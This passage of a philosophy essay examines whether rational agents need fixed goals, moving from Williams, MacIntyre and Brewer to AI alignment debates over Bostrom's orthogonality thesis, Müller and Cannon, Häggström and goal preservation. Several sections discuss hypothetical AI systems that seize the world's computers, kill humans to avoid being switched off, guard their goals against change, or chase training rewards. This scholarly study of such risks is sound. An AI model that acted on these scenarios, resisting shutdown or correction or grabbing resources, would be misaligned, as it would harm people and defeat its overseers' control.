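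This covers most of the cases described so far. The council starts from a wish to serve the town, Kate from a wish for a career, and the music student from a wish to love what her teacher loves. Millgram's cases are harder to include if people meet new things that none of their motivations bears on. But Williams can reply that someone who learns to care about a cat already had a disposition to grow fond of animals. Paul's cases raise a different problem, since people can't use imagination to deliberate about an experience they can't imagine. Randell's *Familiar transformative experiences* lists several philosophers who think people can imagine such experiences.

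On this view, Nadia might have a reason to give up the card, even though she wants it more than anything else she has considered. Perhaps she has never vividly pictured the next ten autumns, or her father at eighty. Fehige's view in *Instrumentalism* (2001) would allow a similar criticism. He thinks, roughly, that something matters to a person if she would be pleased to think of it when sober, undistracted and fully aware of what it involved. If Nadia pictured the card in this way and felt nothing, her friends could tell her she doesn't care about it as much as she supposes.

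It is misleading to call Williams's view instrumental, though people often do. He says himself that we can define kinds of rationality that aren't purely means-end. He denies only that an action could be rational for someone regardless of her existing motivations. A reason that held regardless of them would be an external reason, and he argues against such reasons roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, she could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what she did.
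2. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever her motivations are, so it can't explain her action unless she comes to believe in it and this belief motivates her.
3. If she is to come to believe in it because she is considering the matter correctly, she must be able to reach the new motivation by deliberating rationally.
4. Rational deliberation starts from the motivations she already has.
5. If she could reach the new motivation from those, the reason would have been internal all along.
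6. So there are no external reasons.

Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist, his family are wrong to say that he has a reason to. Most readers will agree, but perhaps because they don't think family tradition is a good reason for anyone to become a soldier. The example would be less persuasive if Owen's family were urging him to stop beating his dog.

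Critics of Williams's argument usually attack its claim that deliberation must start from existing motivations, because people who believe in external reasons deny this. In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), McDowell objects instead to the previous step, which assumes that a person must reason her way to seeing a reason correctly. He suggests that something like conversion might bring her to see it. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls the argument "perplexingly weak" as usually read, and proposes that its readers have all misread it.

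McDowell's objection is strong, especially since Williams himself puts conversion on the same continuum as rational thought. But it provides less support for the claim that people with bad ends are irrational. If a man could see what was wrong with his end only by being converted, it is hard to say he reasoned badly beforehand. Williams thinks we can still call such a man cruel, selfish or imprudent, but he considers it "bluff" to add that the man is being irrational.

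For Williams, a person has a reason to change an end only if something in their existing motivations supports the change. An old man might have kept up a feud with his brother for forty years. He has no affection left for his brother, no wish for peace, no fear of dying alone and no interest in what his grandchildren think of him. He has pictured a reconciliation in detail and felt only boredom. For Williams, he has no reason to end the feud, however much better it would be if he did. Someone who believes in external reasons would say that he has a reason but can't see it.

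Williams adds that we can rarely know that somebody is like this. He discusses a man who needs medicine but claims to have no interest in his health. People who insist that the man has a reason to take it may be assuming that, at some level, he must want to be well. We would probably assume something similar about the old man and his brother. Our reactions to such people are therefore hard to use as evidence for external reasons, since we may be attributing to them motives that they lack in the example.

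## Must rational action aim at a goal?

Williams, Schmidtz and Millgram disagree about how people come to have ends, but all three mostly write as if people who act are pursuing some end. A few philosophers reject this assumption because, they say, much of what people do well doesn't aim at a result separate from doing it. Aristotle had said this of acting, which he contrasted with building a house. If these philosophers are right, we can't judge how rational people are in doing such things by their goals and how efficiently they achieve them.

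### Playing chess for sweets

The best-known example is in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants sweets and seldom gets any. He offers her 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and the same again if she wins, and he plays so that winning is hard but possible. She has a good reason to play and to win, but an equally good reason to cheat when he isn't looking.

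MacIntyre imagines a child who plays chess to get sweets. He hopes that she will come to enjoy the particular combination of skills that chess requires. Once she does, cheating is no use to her, because winning that way gives her none of what she now plays for. He calls activities like chess practices. The sweets are external to the practice, because she could get them in other ways. Money, power and fame are also external goods, and the more of them one person has, the less there usually is for everyone else. The goods internal to chess come only from playing it, and the loser of a good game shares in them.

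Beginners have to accept standards they didn't set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* says that someone who simply declares herself a grandmaster has stopped taking part in chess rather than reached the top of it. Experienced players can argue about the standards, and over the centuries they have changed the rules.

MacIntyre is vague about which activities count as practices. He includes chess and farming but not noughts and crosses or planting turnips. Nadia's flying probably isn't a practice either. Somebody could love working out fares the way other people love crosswords, but Nadia just wants the card, and she would presumably be as pleased if the airline renewed it by mistake.

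An instrumentalist can say that the child has exchanged one final end, getting sweets, for another, playing well, and that each good move is a constitutive means to playing well. This is a fair description of the child a year later, but it doesn't explain how her end changed, since nobody could have told her at the start what was good about playing well in terms that would have made her want to.

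### Finding out what one is doing

Talbot Brewer's *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) concentrates on this kind of learning. Brewer objects to a "world-making" view of action, on which every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about. People who hold this view can allow that someone sings for the sake of singing, but they have to describe her as wanting to bring it about that she sings. In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tamar Schapiro points out that many of the philosophers Brewer criticises have tried to reject this view themselves, though she allows that they may not have found an alternative.

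Brewer calls friendship, conversation, philosophy and art "dialectical" activities. People begin with a dim sense of what is good about them, and each attempt makes that sense clearer, which changes their idea of what doing the activity well involves. For example, two neighbours who start playing duets may at first be happy to finish at the same time. After a few months they notice that neither has been listening to the other's phrasing, and finishing together no longer seems like enough. Brewer takes this pattern from Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who thought that people who long for God want to understand something they can never fully grasp.

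The student in Callard's *Aspiration* learns to love classical music in a similar way, but could one day succeed. With the activities Brewer describes, people never finish learning what they are for. He thinks the same is true of inquiry. In *Talbot Brewer Responds* (2011), he says that the aim of inquiry is to understand the world and our place in it, since a person could know a great many facts that were all trivial.

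The world-making view can accommodate more of this than Brewer allows. "Playing better than we do now, whatever that involves" describes a state of affairs, and the neighbours may well want it. But they can't use that description to choose what to practise until they have played a good deal. So the example is better evidence that planning has limits than that the neighbours have no goal.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

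Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, applies MacIntyre's idea to AI. Grietzer claims that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. He thinks people have practices instead. He defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for judging actions and resources for acting. He focuses on practices in which actions that score well by the criteria lead reliably, though not always, to more actions that score well.

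Grietzer's formula for acting rationally in a practice is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness tries to make herself and other people kinder, and does it by being kind. Similarly, gymnasts practise flips partly to get better at flips. Grietzer thinks we need both parts of the formula, promoting x and doing it x-ingly. If friends talked openly only as a means to friendship, it would be hard to say what friendship consisted of. But if they never cared where their talk led, it would be an empty ritual.

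His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who tried to say what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, including elegance, clarity and strong results, and observes that good work may have some and lack others. But he notices that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the rest, and that the best work belongs to a larger story that keeps producing new mathematics. Tao tentatively suggests that a single kind of quality may lie behind them all.

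Grietzer infers that a mathematician usually doesn't have to choose between doing excellent mathematics and doing whatever will lead to the most excellent mathematics. As long as she considers only mathematical actions, the two are roughly the same. He mentions an exception in which a billionaire promises $100 billion for research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would help mathematics more than almost any theorem, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics.

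When a whole and its parts keep promoting one another, Grietzer takes this as evidence that people have picked out something worth caring about for itself. People often treat usefulness as a reason to doubt that something is valuable in itself. If freedom makes people healthier, more comfortable and longer-lived, an economist may decide that it is only a means to those things, and that valuing it separately would count them twice. Grietzer's view fits the way people argue for things they love. A physicist defending quantum mechanics will mention the technology that came from it, without meaning that the technology is its only value.

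The causal links are weaker evidence than Grietzer suggests. Sleeping well makes people healthier and calmer, and being healthy and calm helps them sleep, yet few people conclude from this that sleep is valuable for its own sake. A feud between two families also sustains itself, because each well-planned insult provokes a better-planned one. Grietzer accepts that bad ways of acting can spread themselves too, and he requires the parts of a practice to seem valuable already. So the links can support the judgement that elegant proofs are good, but only after somebody has made it.

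### Would such a mathematician seize the planet?

An AI system that wanted there to be as much good mathematics as possible might try to take over the world's computers. Grietzer thinks that one trained to promote mathematics mathematically would want to shape the future only by producing excellent work for other mathematicians to build on. This restraint also protects a practice from its members' mistakes. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's point that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably turn to methods such as fraud, and he thinks people can collaborate in science only because most scientists don't work this way.

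But he admits it is hard to say which actions are part of doing mathematics. Picking up a pen probably counts, and perhaps taking the bus to the office. He also asks whether buying amphetamines counts, and whether it counts when an AI system searches the web for papers or "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks these questions have answers, and that the prospects for a safe system are good but not simple.

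Grietzer suggests that getting resources belongs to separate "support practices" with their own standards, as a couples' therapist helps a marriage without being part of it. This isn't enough, because a therapist on Mars devoted to one couple might strip the Earth of resources to serve them better. So he adds virtues such as kindness and honesty, which he treats as practices that apply to everything one does.

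He sketches a rule for them. The agent scores each act for how kind it is, then adds a score for how much kindness it can expect in its own later acts. The second score has a lower maximum than the first. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3. An act that scores 8 for its own kindness and 1 for later kindness totals 9. The agent would prefer a slightly less kind act that leads to more kindness later, scoring 7 and 2.5 for a total of 9.5. But a cruel act that scores 1 for its own kindness can never total more than 4, however much kindness would follow.

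Grietzer thinks the same approach would work for qualities developers want in an AI system, such as being open to correction. A system that tried to maximise its openness to correction over its lifetime might fight anyone who wanted to change it. A system that only had a rule against lying might find ways round the rule. He also expects his kind of agent to be stable, because learning strengthens whatever succeeds, so an agent that succeeds by being kind becomes more disposed to kindness. A government that promotes democracy with a secret police, by contrast, funds an organisation that may end up controlling it.

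These arguments are plausible, but he reports no experiments. An appendix lists conditions that training would have to meet, for example that a system can always get better at any ability it needs without becoming less kind. He allows that the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but says that nice ones can still improve. That improvement may not be enough for a company whose rival employs ruthless ones. Love of mathematics also does little to keep the AI mathematician from seizing the planet. It refrains mostly out of kindness and honesty, which its developers must already have managed to instill.

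### What does a person like me do?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) also does without a built-in goal, but it aims to explain how people behave. It models a person as something like a large language model, a program trained to continue text. The person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, rather than working out which option is best.

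In their example, the model is given the information that Alice sees an apple and a banana. It retrieves two memories, that she is hungry and that she likes apples, and then answers the question "What does Alice do next?" The likely answer, that she eats the apple, becomes her action and is added to her memory. If the model had also retrieved a request from her friend Bob to save him the apple, she would probably have eaten the banana. Leibo and colleagues think people do sometimes list their options, predict the consequences and pick the one with the highest expected value. But they regard this as a routine people learn for situations where it is appropriate, perhaps including choosing a mortgage.

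The model represents Alice's liking for apples as a sentence, which plays much the same role as a preference. Leibo and colleagues can reply that nobody had to put a number on it and that experience can change it. That is a real difference, but Alice still has goals, even if none of them is fixed. They also hold that the content of norms is largely arbitrary, so acting appropriately need not be acting well. Nadia, for example, may ask herself every autumn what a person with her card does then, and book the flights even if that is not acting well.

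### Isn't everyone maximising something?

A decision theorist can reply that everyone maximises some utility function, however kindly or appropriately they act. Whatever a person does, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history of the world in which she does exactly that, and 0 to every other history, so that her actions maximise utility. Grietzer accepts that we can redescribe any policy in this way.

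We can also describe a stone rolling downhill as maximizing a function that gives 1 to whatever it does, so this kind of description doesn't show that anyone has a goal. A better test is to write the goal down in advance and see what it predicts in a new situation. The goal of getting sweets passes, because it predicts that MacIntyre's pupil will cheat when her teacher leaves the room and stop playing when he runs out of sweets. The function that gives 1 to whatever she does fails, because we can't fill in its values until she has acted.

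Some redescriptions are more informative. If we say that the child who loves chess has the goal of winning fairly, we can predict that she won't cheat, and instrumentalists are entitled to say this. But this makes how she acts part of the result she wants, which makes her a different sort of agent. Suppose one lie would stop ten other people from lying. Someone who wants as little lying as possible will tell it, while someone who wants to be honest may refuse. A utility function can represent either person, so knowing that both maximise utility doesn't help us distinguish them. Grietzer therefore defines the agents he is arguing against more narrowly. With everything else held fixed, the value they give to a whole course of events hardly depends on whether they perform the act they are considering.

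Redescribing an action as aimed at a goal works worst when people's standards change as they learn. The neighbours who play duets will care about phrasing by the spring, but nobody can include that in their utility function in January without already knowing that they will. We could instead say their goal is "playing well, as they will come to understand it". That would be true, but we would have to know a good deal about music to predict anything from it.

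The theory of appropriateness has to pass the same test, because whatever Alice eats, someone can say that this is what a person like Alice does. Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler than theories that need utilities, since the modeller has to choose the utilities and small changes in them can alter the results. But a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing isn't a simple assumption either. Its advantage is that anyone can run it beforehand and see what it predicts Alice will do.

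### Projects that need a target

In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schapiro's main worry is that Brewer may have left no room for action at all. Her love of philosophy might make her want to write a paper on a certain topic, and she fulfils that desire if and only if she writes the paper. But as she reads Brewer, people's actions only express their love of philosophy, as laughing expresses joy, and it is hard to see how anyone could fulfil or frustrate a desire of that kind.

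She is surely right that people need targets. Engineers have to know from the beginning how far a bridge must reach and what it must carry. Brewer and Grietzer can still say that the standards of a practice may take precedence over its members' targets. A mathematician might spend six years trying to prove a conjecture and then find a counterexample. She has missed her target, but if the counterexample opens up a new field, her colleagues may admire it more than the proof she wanted. This example supports a weaker claim than Grietzer's. Rational people have goals, but they can judge some of them by the standards of an activity and not only by a further goal.

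In other work, the result matters more than anything internal to the activity. *Aligning to Virtues*, an online essay, proposes giving AI systems virtues such as integrity and kindness, partly because its author would want the same of politicians. One commenter asks whether we would want the American aviation regulator run by a system that was honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, when what we care about is whether planes crash. Another replies that a system whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes.

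Each of them is right about the other's oversimplified picture. A good aviation regulator wants planes to land safely, a result separate from her regulating. But pilots are more likely to admit their mistakes to her if she is honest and fair, and she also has to remember that people want to travel.

### What would a machine's own practices be?

A reader commenting on Grietzer's essay accepts much of it for people but asks what it would mean for a machine "to machine machinically". If a machine's nature is to optimise, Grietzer's formula amounts only to optimising optimisation optimally. If machines have some other excellence, Grietzer needs to say what it is and why it would resemble human virtues. The reader adds that training machines in human virtues imposes standards on them from outside, much as a dishonest scientist imposes his own theory on science. Still, the reader suspects that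 human virtues are the best option until we know more.

The complaint about outside standards is weak, because every practice imposes its standards on beginners. The child who played chess for sweets wasn't born with its standards either. A machine trained on human writing might likewise join human mathematics without needing a mathematics of its own. But MacIntyre's example depends on the child coming to enjoy the game. If she never did, she might still become a very strong player, but she would cheat whenever it got her more sweets. Rewarding a machine for good proofs is like giving the child sweets, and developers can't tell from the proofs alone whether the machine has come to care about anything besides the reward.

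## Would a general intelligence question its own goals?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to notice when its goal is worthless and look for a better one. Some people expect it to do so whatever it comes to care about in training.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that most intelligent machines would have strange goals. But Bostrom thinks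 it would be easier to build a machine that wants to count sand than one with human values.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning in general. On this definition the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, because an agent can search for good plans whatever its goals are. Bostrom mentions Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, because the thesis requires only that such a man could be highly intelligent. That seems right, since the man might be very good at scheduling his operations to suit his preferences.

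Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom says he doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom adds that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but that an agent could be faultless at means-end reasoning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

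This last reply protects the thesis, but if people can understand moral facts and the machine can't, then people can think about something the machine can't. It would then be odd to call the machine's intelligence general, even though the machine might still be dangerous.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think this difficulty undermines the usual argument that AI might wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument like this:

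1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise goes back to an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and machines would soon far surpass people. Anyone who finds this plausible is imagining a machine that has human abilities to a greater degree. Bostrom himself defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

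Müller and Cannon accept the first premise if "intelligence" means general intelligence. They accept the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include reflecting on the goal. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

One could answer that whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence, because general intelligence includes it. Müller and Cannon reasonably reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of what the machine can do. Similarly, a person who knows both arithmetic and history can't hold just any opinion about the Second World War, even though her skill at arithmetic is compatible with all of them.

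To repair the argument, one would have to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon say that a person brought up to want nothing but paperclips could think about this goal and revise it. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful, because it isn't clear how a machine with no other kind of intelligence could escape human control.

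### Looking up from the board

DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, but it threatens nobody and contains no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for such a program to become dangerous. They discuss an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of anyone turning it off. It might eventually conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to keep winning.

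A computer can reach that conclusion only by considering much more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where a frame is the range of things a problem-solver treats as relevant. In their example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events change what matters. She may decide to withdraw and lose the battle in order to win the war.

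The chess computer would have to think like the general. But Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame to include power stations and human psychology would not also consider whether winning at chess is important. They think any limit on how far the frame can widen would be arbitrary.

They list fourteen thoughts that might occur to a vastly improved Go-playing system. People who believe in the danger suppose that it could have the first four: that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. The same people suppose that it could not have the other ten. These include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering and violate people's rights, that stabbing someone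 hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that some things are more important than its winning at Go.

A purely instrumental reasoner could easily have several of these ten thoughts. A machine that planned to dominate the world would need to know that people would suffer and would think it was violating their rights, or it couldn't predict who would resist. It would have to know that stabbing hurts. It would also see some use in having consistent goals, if only to avoid losing money as Tom did on his flats. It would not reach the parts of these thoughts that count against winning for some reason other than winning: that the pain should be avoided, that people's rights deserve respect, that something matters more than Go. There is therefore a principled line between facts that bear on the goal and verdicts about the goal itself.

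Like the computer, the general does not question her final goal. She changes her mind about the battle because she wants to win the war. She would be a better example for Müller and Cannon if she came to doubt that anyone should be fighting the war. Some generals have had such doubts, so a general intelligence can evidently question its own goals. But a general who never had them might be just as good at seeing how the problem had changed.

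Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, objects that "accessible" can mean two things: that a machine can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent machine could consider anything a human can, so all fourteen thoughts are accessible in the first sense. In the second sense, more intelligence can make a thought less accessible. Häggström's example is the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, which an intelligent agent is unlikely to believe because it is false.

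Whether the Go-playing machine would conclude that killing all humans has negative utility therefore depends on whether it does. Häggström thinks that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so if the killing wouldn't affect the number of games won, its utility is exactly zero. This is a hasty claim about what words mean, because a machine that understood English would know that people who call keeping a promise better than breaking it aren't talking about Go. If what they mean is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to find that out. Häggström considers this possibility but doubts that the machine would care.

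### Why would it keep its goal?

Müller and Cannon describe four ways an intelligent agent might keep its goal, and Häggström rules out two of them. He thinks a machine that couldn't reflect on its goals wouldn't be superintelligent. He also thinks a machine couldn't revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because a machine's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligent machine would reflect on its final goals, which might depend on how people design it, but he expects it would hardly ever revise them.

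His argument is about a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something leads it to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. If it expects to make a billion by keeping its present goal and a thousand by switching, it won't switch.

Bostrom calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity" and lists it among the things almost any intelligent agent would have reason to pursue, along with staying in existence and acquiring resources. It applies only to final goals, since an agent will often drop a subgoal when it learns something new.

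An agent sometimes has reason to change even its final goals. It might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals. It might also change its goals because it already wants to become compassionate. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the other machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

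Bostrom says people also sometimes knowingly change their final goals. Someone who has never much liked children may decide to have one, expecting that she will come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests she might already want to be the kind of person who cares about somebody else in this way. She would then be rather like Schmidtz's Kate, who wanted a career and so came to love surgery.

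The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal was never simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it came across something worthier. A defender of instrumental reason can say much the same about the adult who lets a child win at chess, and this reply may be true in a particular case. But if Häggström can use it whenever a machine gives up a goal after thinking about it, no machine could count as evidence against him.

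Häggström's opponents reject an earlier step in his argument, the claim that the machine must use its present goal as the standard. People don't usually judge goals this way. A member of parliament who wonders whether a law is unjust doesn't ask whether repealing it would lead more people to obey it. Anyone who believes in external reasons, or agrees with Plato that people can be wrong about what is worth having, thinks an agent can judge its goal by something other than that goal. Häggström's argument assumes this is impossible, so it can't show that they are wrong.

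His argument does work for one kind of machine, which *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes as purely fixated on maximising something and intelligent enough to predict that an action would change what it maximises. Such a machine will never choose that action. If every decision it makes depends on how many paperclips it expects to result, so does the decision whether to keep deciding that way. We can't tell from this whether every general intelligence would be such a machine.

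Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused. They don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one thing after another and are easily influenced. The paperclip maker knows exactly what it wants. He says its closest human equivalent may be a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and they may see their situation perfectly clearly when they wish this. The paperclip maker is calmer than the addict because it has no other desires that could give rise to such a wish, but its single-mindedness doesn't make it wiser.

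### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Häggström and Bostrom both assume that an instrumentally rational agent has a reason to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that an agent is irrational if it abandons the goal. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an abandoned goal is no longer one of its goals.

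A critic of the paper on the forum LessWrong adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button. On the first day she has the goal and is busy painting. On the second day she isn't painting, but she no longer wants a blue wall. On the paper's argument, she isn't irrational at any time.

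The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational to make sure today that one will lack the means to one's goal tomorrow, for instance by throwing away the paint. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because Marian will never fail to achieve a goal she has at the time. The critic replies that people are instrumentally irrational because they don't take means they know to be necessary, not because they fail to achieve a goal.

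Under Broome's version of the requirement, each side seems partly right. On the first day Marian intends to paint the wall blue and believes that she must press the button to do so, but she doesn't intend to press it. This is incoherent, but on the wide form of the requirement she could become coherent either by intending to press the button or by giving up her goal that day. So instrumental rationality lets her drop the goal, but not keep it while knowingly letting it lapse.

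Other commenters suspect that the paper depends on an unusual idea of how an agent looks ahead. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and has two days left to run. It could switch its goal to stamps tonight, and would then make 500 stamps and no paperclips tomorrow. Whether it should switch depends on how it scores its options.

| How the machine scores its options | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to stamps |
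|---|---|---|
| Both days by the goal it has now | 200 | 100 |
| Each day by the goal it has that day | 200 | 600 |
| Today only | 100 | 100 |

A machine that judges future outcomes by its current goal will protect that goal. One that judges them by whatever goal it will have at the time will want to switch, and would do even better to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to achieve. One that considers only the present has no preference. Häggström and Bostrom have the first kind in mind, and the commenters think that Southan and colleagues must be assuming one of the others. Southan denies this in the same discussion, saying that the argument concerns what instrumental rationality forbids and doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

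He is entitled to say this, but it means the argument offers little reassurance. The first machine in the table may be permitted to give up paperclips, but nothing in it would lead it to do so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumentally rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. Southan accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals. He objects that Bostrom meant to draw a conclusion about any likely superintelligence, however alien, from instrumental rationality alone.

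The remaining disagreement is largely about what it means to have a goal. Some desires matter to a person only as long as she has them. A woman who wants an ice cream wouldn't mind losing the desire on the way to the shop. But if she wants her son to be safe, she would be horrified by a drug that made her stop caring about him, because she wants him to be safe, not just to have her desire satisfied. One commenter says that the AI systems we should worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Southan replies that a final goal is just a goal an agent pursues for its own sake, and that a machine's final goals might be much shallower than Gandhi's, particularly if it can't feel pleasure or pain. That is possible, but nobody in the discussion knows how to build a very useful machine with only shallow goals.

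### What counts as a paperclip?

So far the paperclip maker has had a precise goal, but in practice its goal might leave a great deal open. It might not specify how much a paperclip must weigh, for example, and the same steel makes a thousand times as many paperclips if each weighs a milligram instead of a gram. The machine also has to decide whether something still counts as a paperclip once there is no paper. It can't settle these questions by asking which answer leads to more paperclips, because it doesn't yet know what to count. If it chose the definition that gave the highest number, it could count every atom as a paperclip and stop work.

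A machine with a vague goal therefore has to reason about its end before it can look for means. This is specification, which the town council did when it worked out what "a good library" would be. The machine might consider what people use paperclips for, what its designers had in mind, and which definition best fits its other goals. Häggström's argument doesn't apply here, since there isn't yet a definite goal to preserve.

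It is harder to show that the machine would end up with a good goal. Its designers could define a paperclip by its exact shape, weight and alloy, leaving the machine nothing to work out. Even without that definition, it could learn what paperclips are for without caring whether anyone ever files a document. As Schmidtz objected, specifying an end leaves the general end in place, and no sensible definition of "paperclip" includes a rainforest. The argument is stronger for vaguer goals. A machine whose goal was to be helpful would have to decide whether to help Nadia book her flights or help her think about why she wants them, which would require some view of what is good for her.

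Limits on time and memory also restrict the goals an agent can have. No real machine could work out how each of its possible actions would affect the number of paperclips in the distant future. It would have to rely on habits and rules of thumb, and act on whichever subgoal had its attention, as Simon said people do. It might even discard part of its goal. Bostrom points out that storing and using every detail of a utility function uses resources. Suppose one clause, about platinum clips, has a one in a million chance of mattering, and would then be worth 1,000 paperclips. Its expected value is a thousandth of a paperclip. If the machine could use the memory that clause takes up to make one more paperclip, it should delete the clause.

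Limits like these make it unlikely that a real machine would pursue any goal as single-mindedly as the paperclip maker in the story. But they don't make good goals more likely than bad ones. If anything, they make simple goals more likely, and wanting paperclips is much simpler than wanting people to flourish.

The limits might matter more during training. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers train most leading AI systems partly by rewarding them, and that a system can become very skilled at earning almost any reward. But a system rewarded only for curing a disease outright, for example, would almost never get a reward and so would have nothing to learn from. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system in the full range of complicated human tasks using any reward they chose. If they couldn't, then having those abilities would rule out some goals.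 He thinks critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show something of this kind. Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other would help these critics if it proved correct.

### Would moral truth make a difference?

Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are wrong, a machine that reflected on its goal might find nothing to discover. Müller and Cannon consider this as a way to rescue the argument about existential risk. If any goal is as good as any other, nobody can really reflect on goals, and even a general intelligence could have any goal at all. But they think that people who warn about AI would then have to add that extinction is only a "risk" in their own ethics. It might be a good outcome in somebody else's ethics, and there would be no way to discuss who was right.

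This isn't a serious difficulty, because people can call an avalanche a risk to a village without settling any question in ethics. They mean that it might kill the villagers. Häggström also rejects the idea that only realists can discuss ethics. He says he is sceptical about moral realism but argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He could do so by appealing to other things people care about, as the father of the unhappy pianist does when he questions his ambitions for her.

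If there are moral truths, a machine could presumably learn them, but Häggström thinks that learning them wouldn't be enough to change its goal. Suppose that morality consisted of the Ten Commandments. The machine might work out that killing everyone would break them, but disregard this because it cares only about Go. We could be sure that it would spare us only if three claims were all true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is, and any such agent that knows what it is will act on it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The third claim is a very strong form of moral internalism, since many internalists hold only that moral judgements bring some motivation, which other desires can outweigh.

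He admits that if the Tall Order holds, most of his reasoning about the paperclip maker fails, and that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular. He had said that a machine that switched to preserving ecosystems couldn't have had paperclips as its final goal. But this assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, and if the Tall Order holds, a sufficiently intelligent one can't. He is right to concede this, and few defenders of the orthogonality thesis do so as plainly. He still thinks the risk argument survives, because nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, and a risk requires only some chance that things will go wrong.

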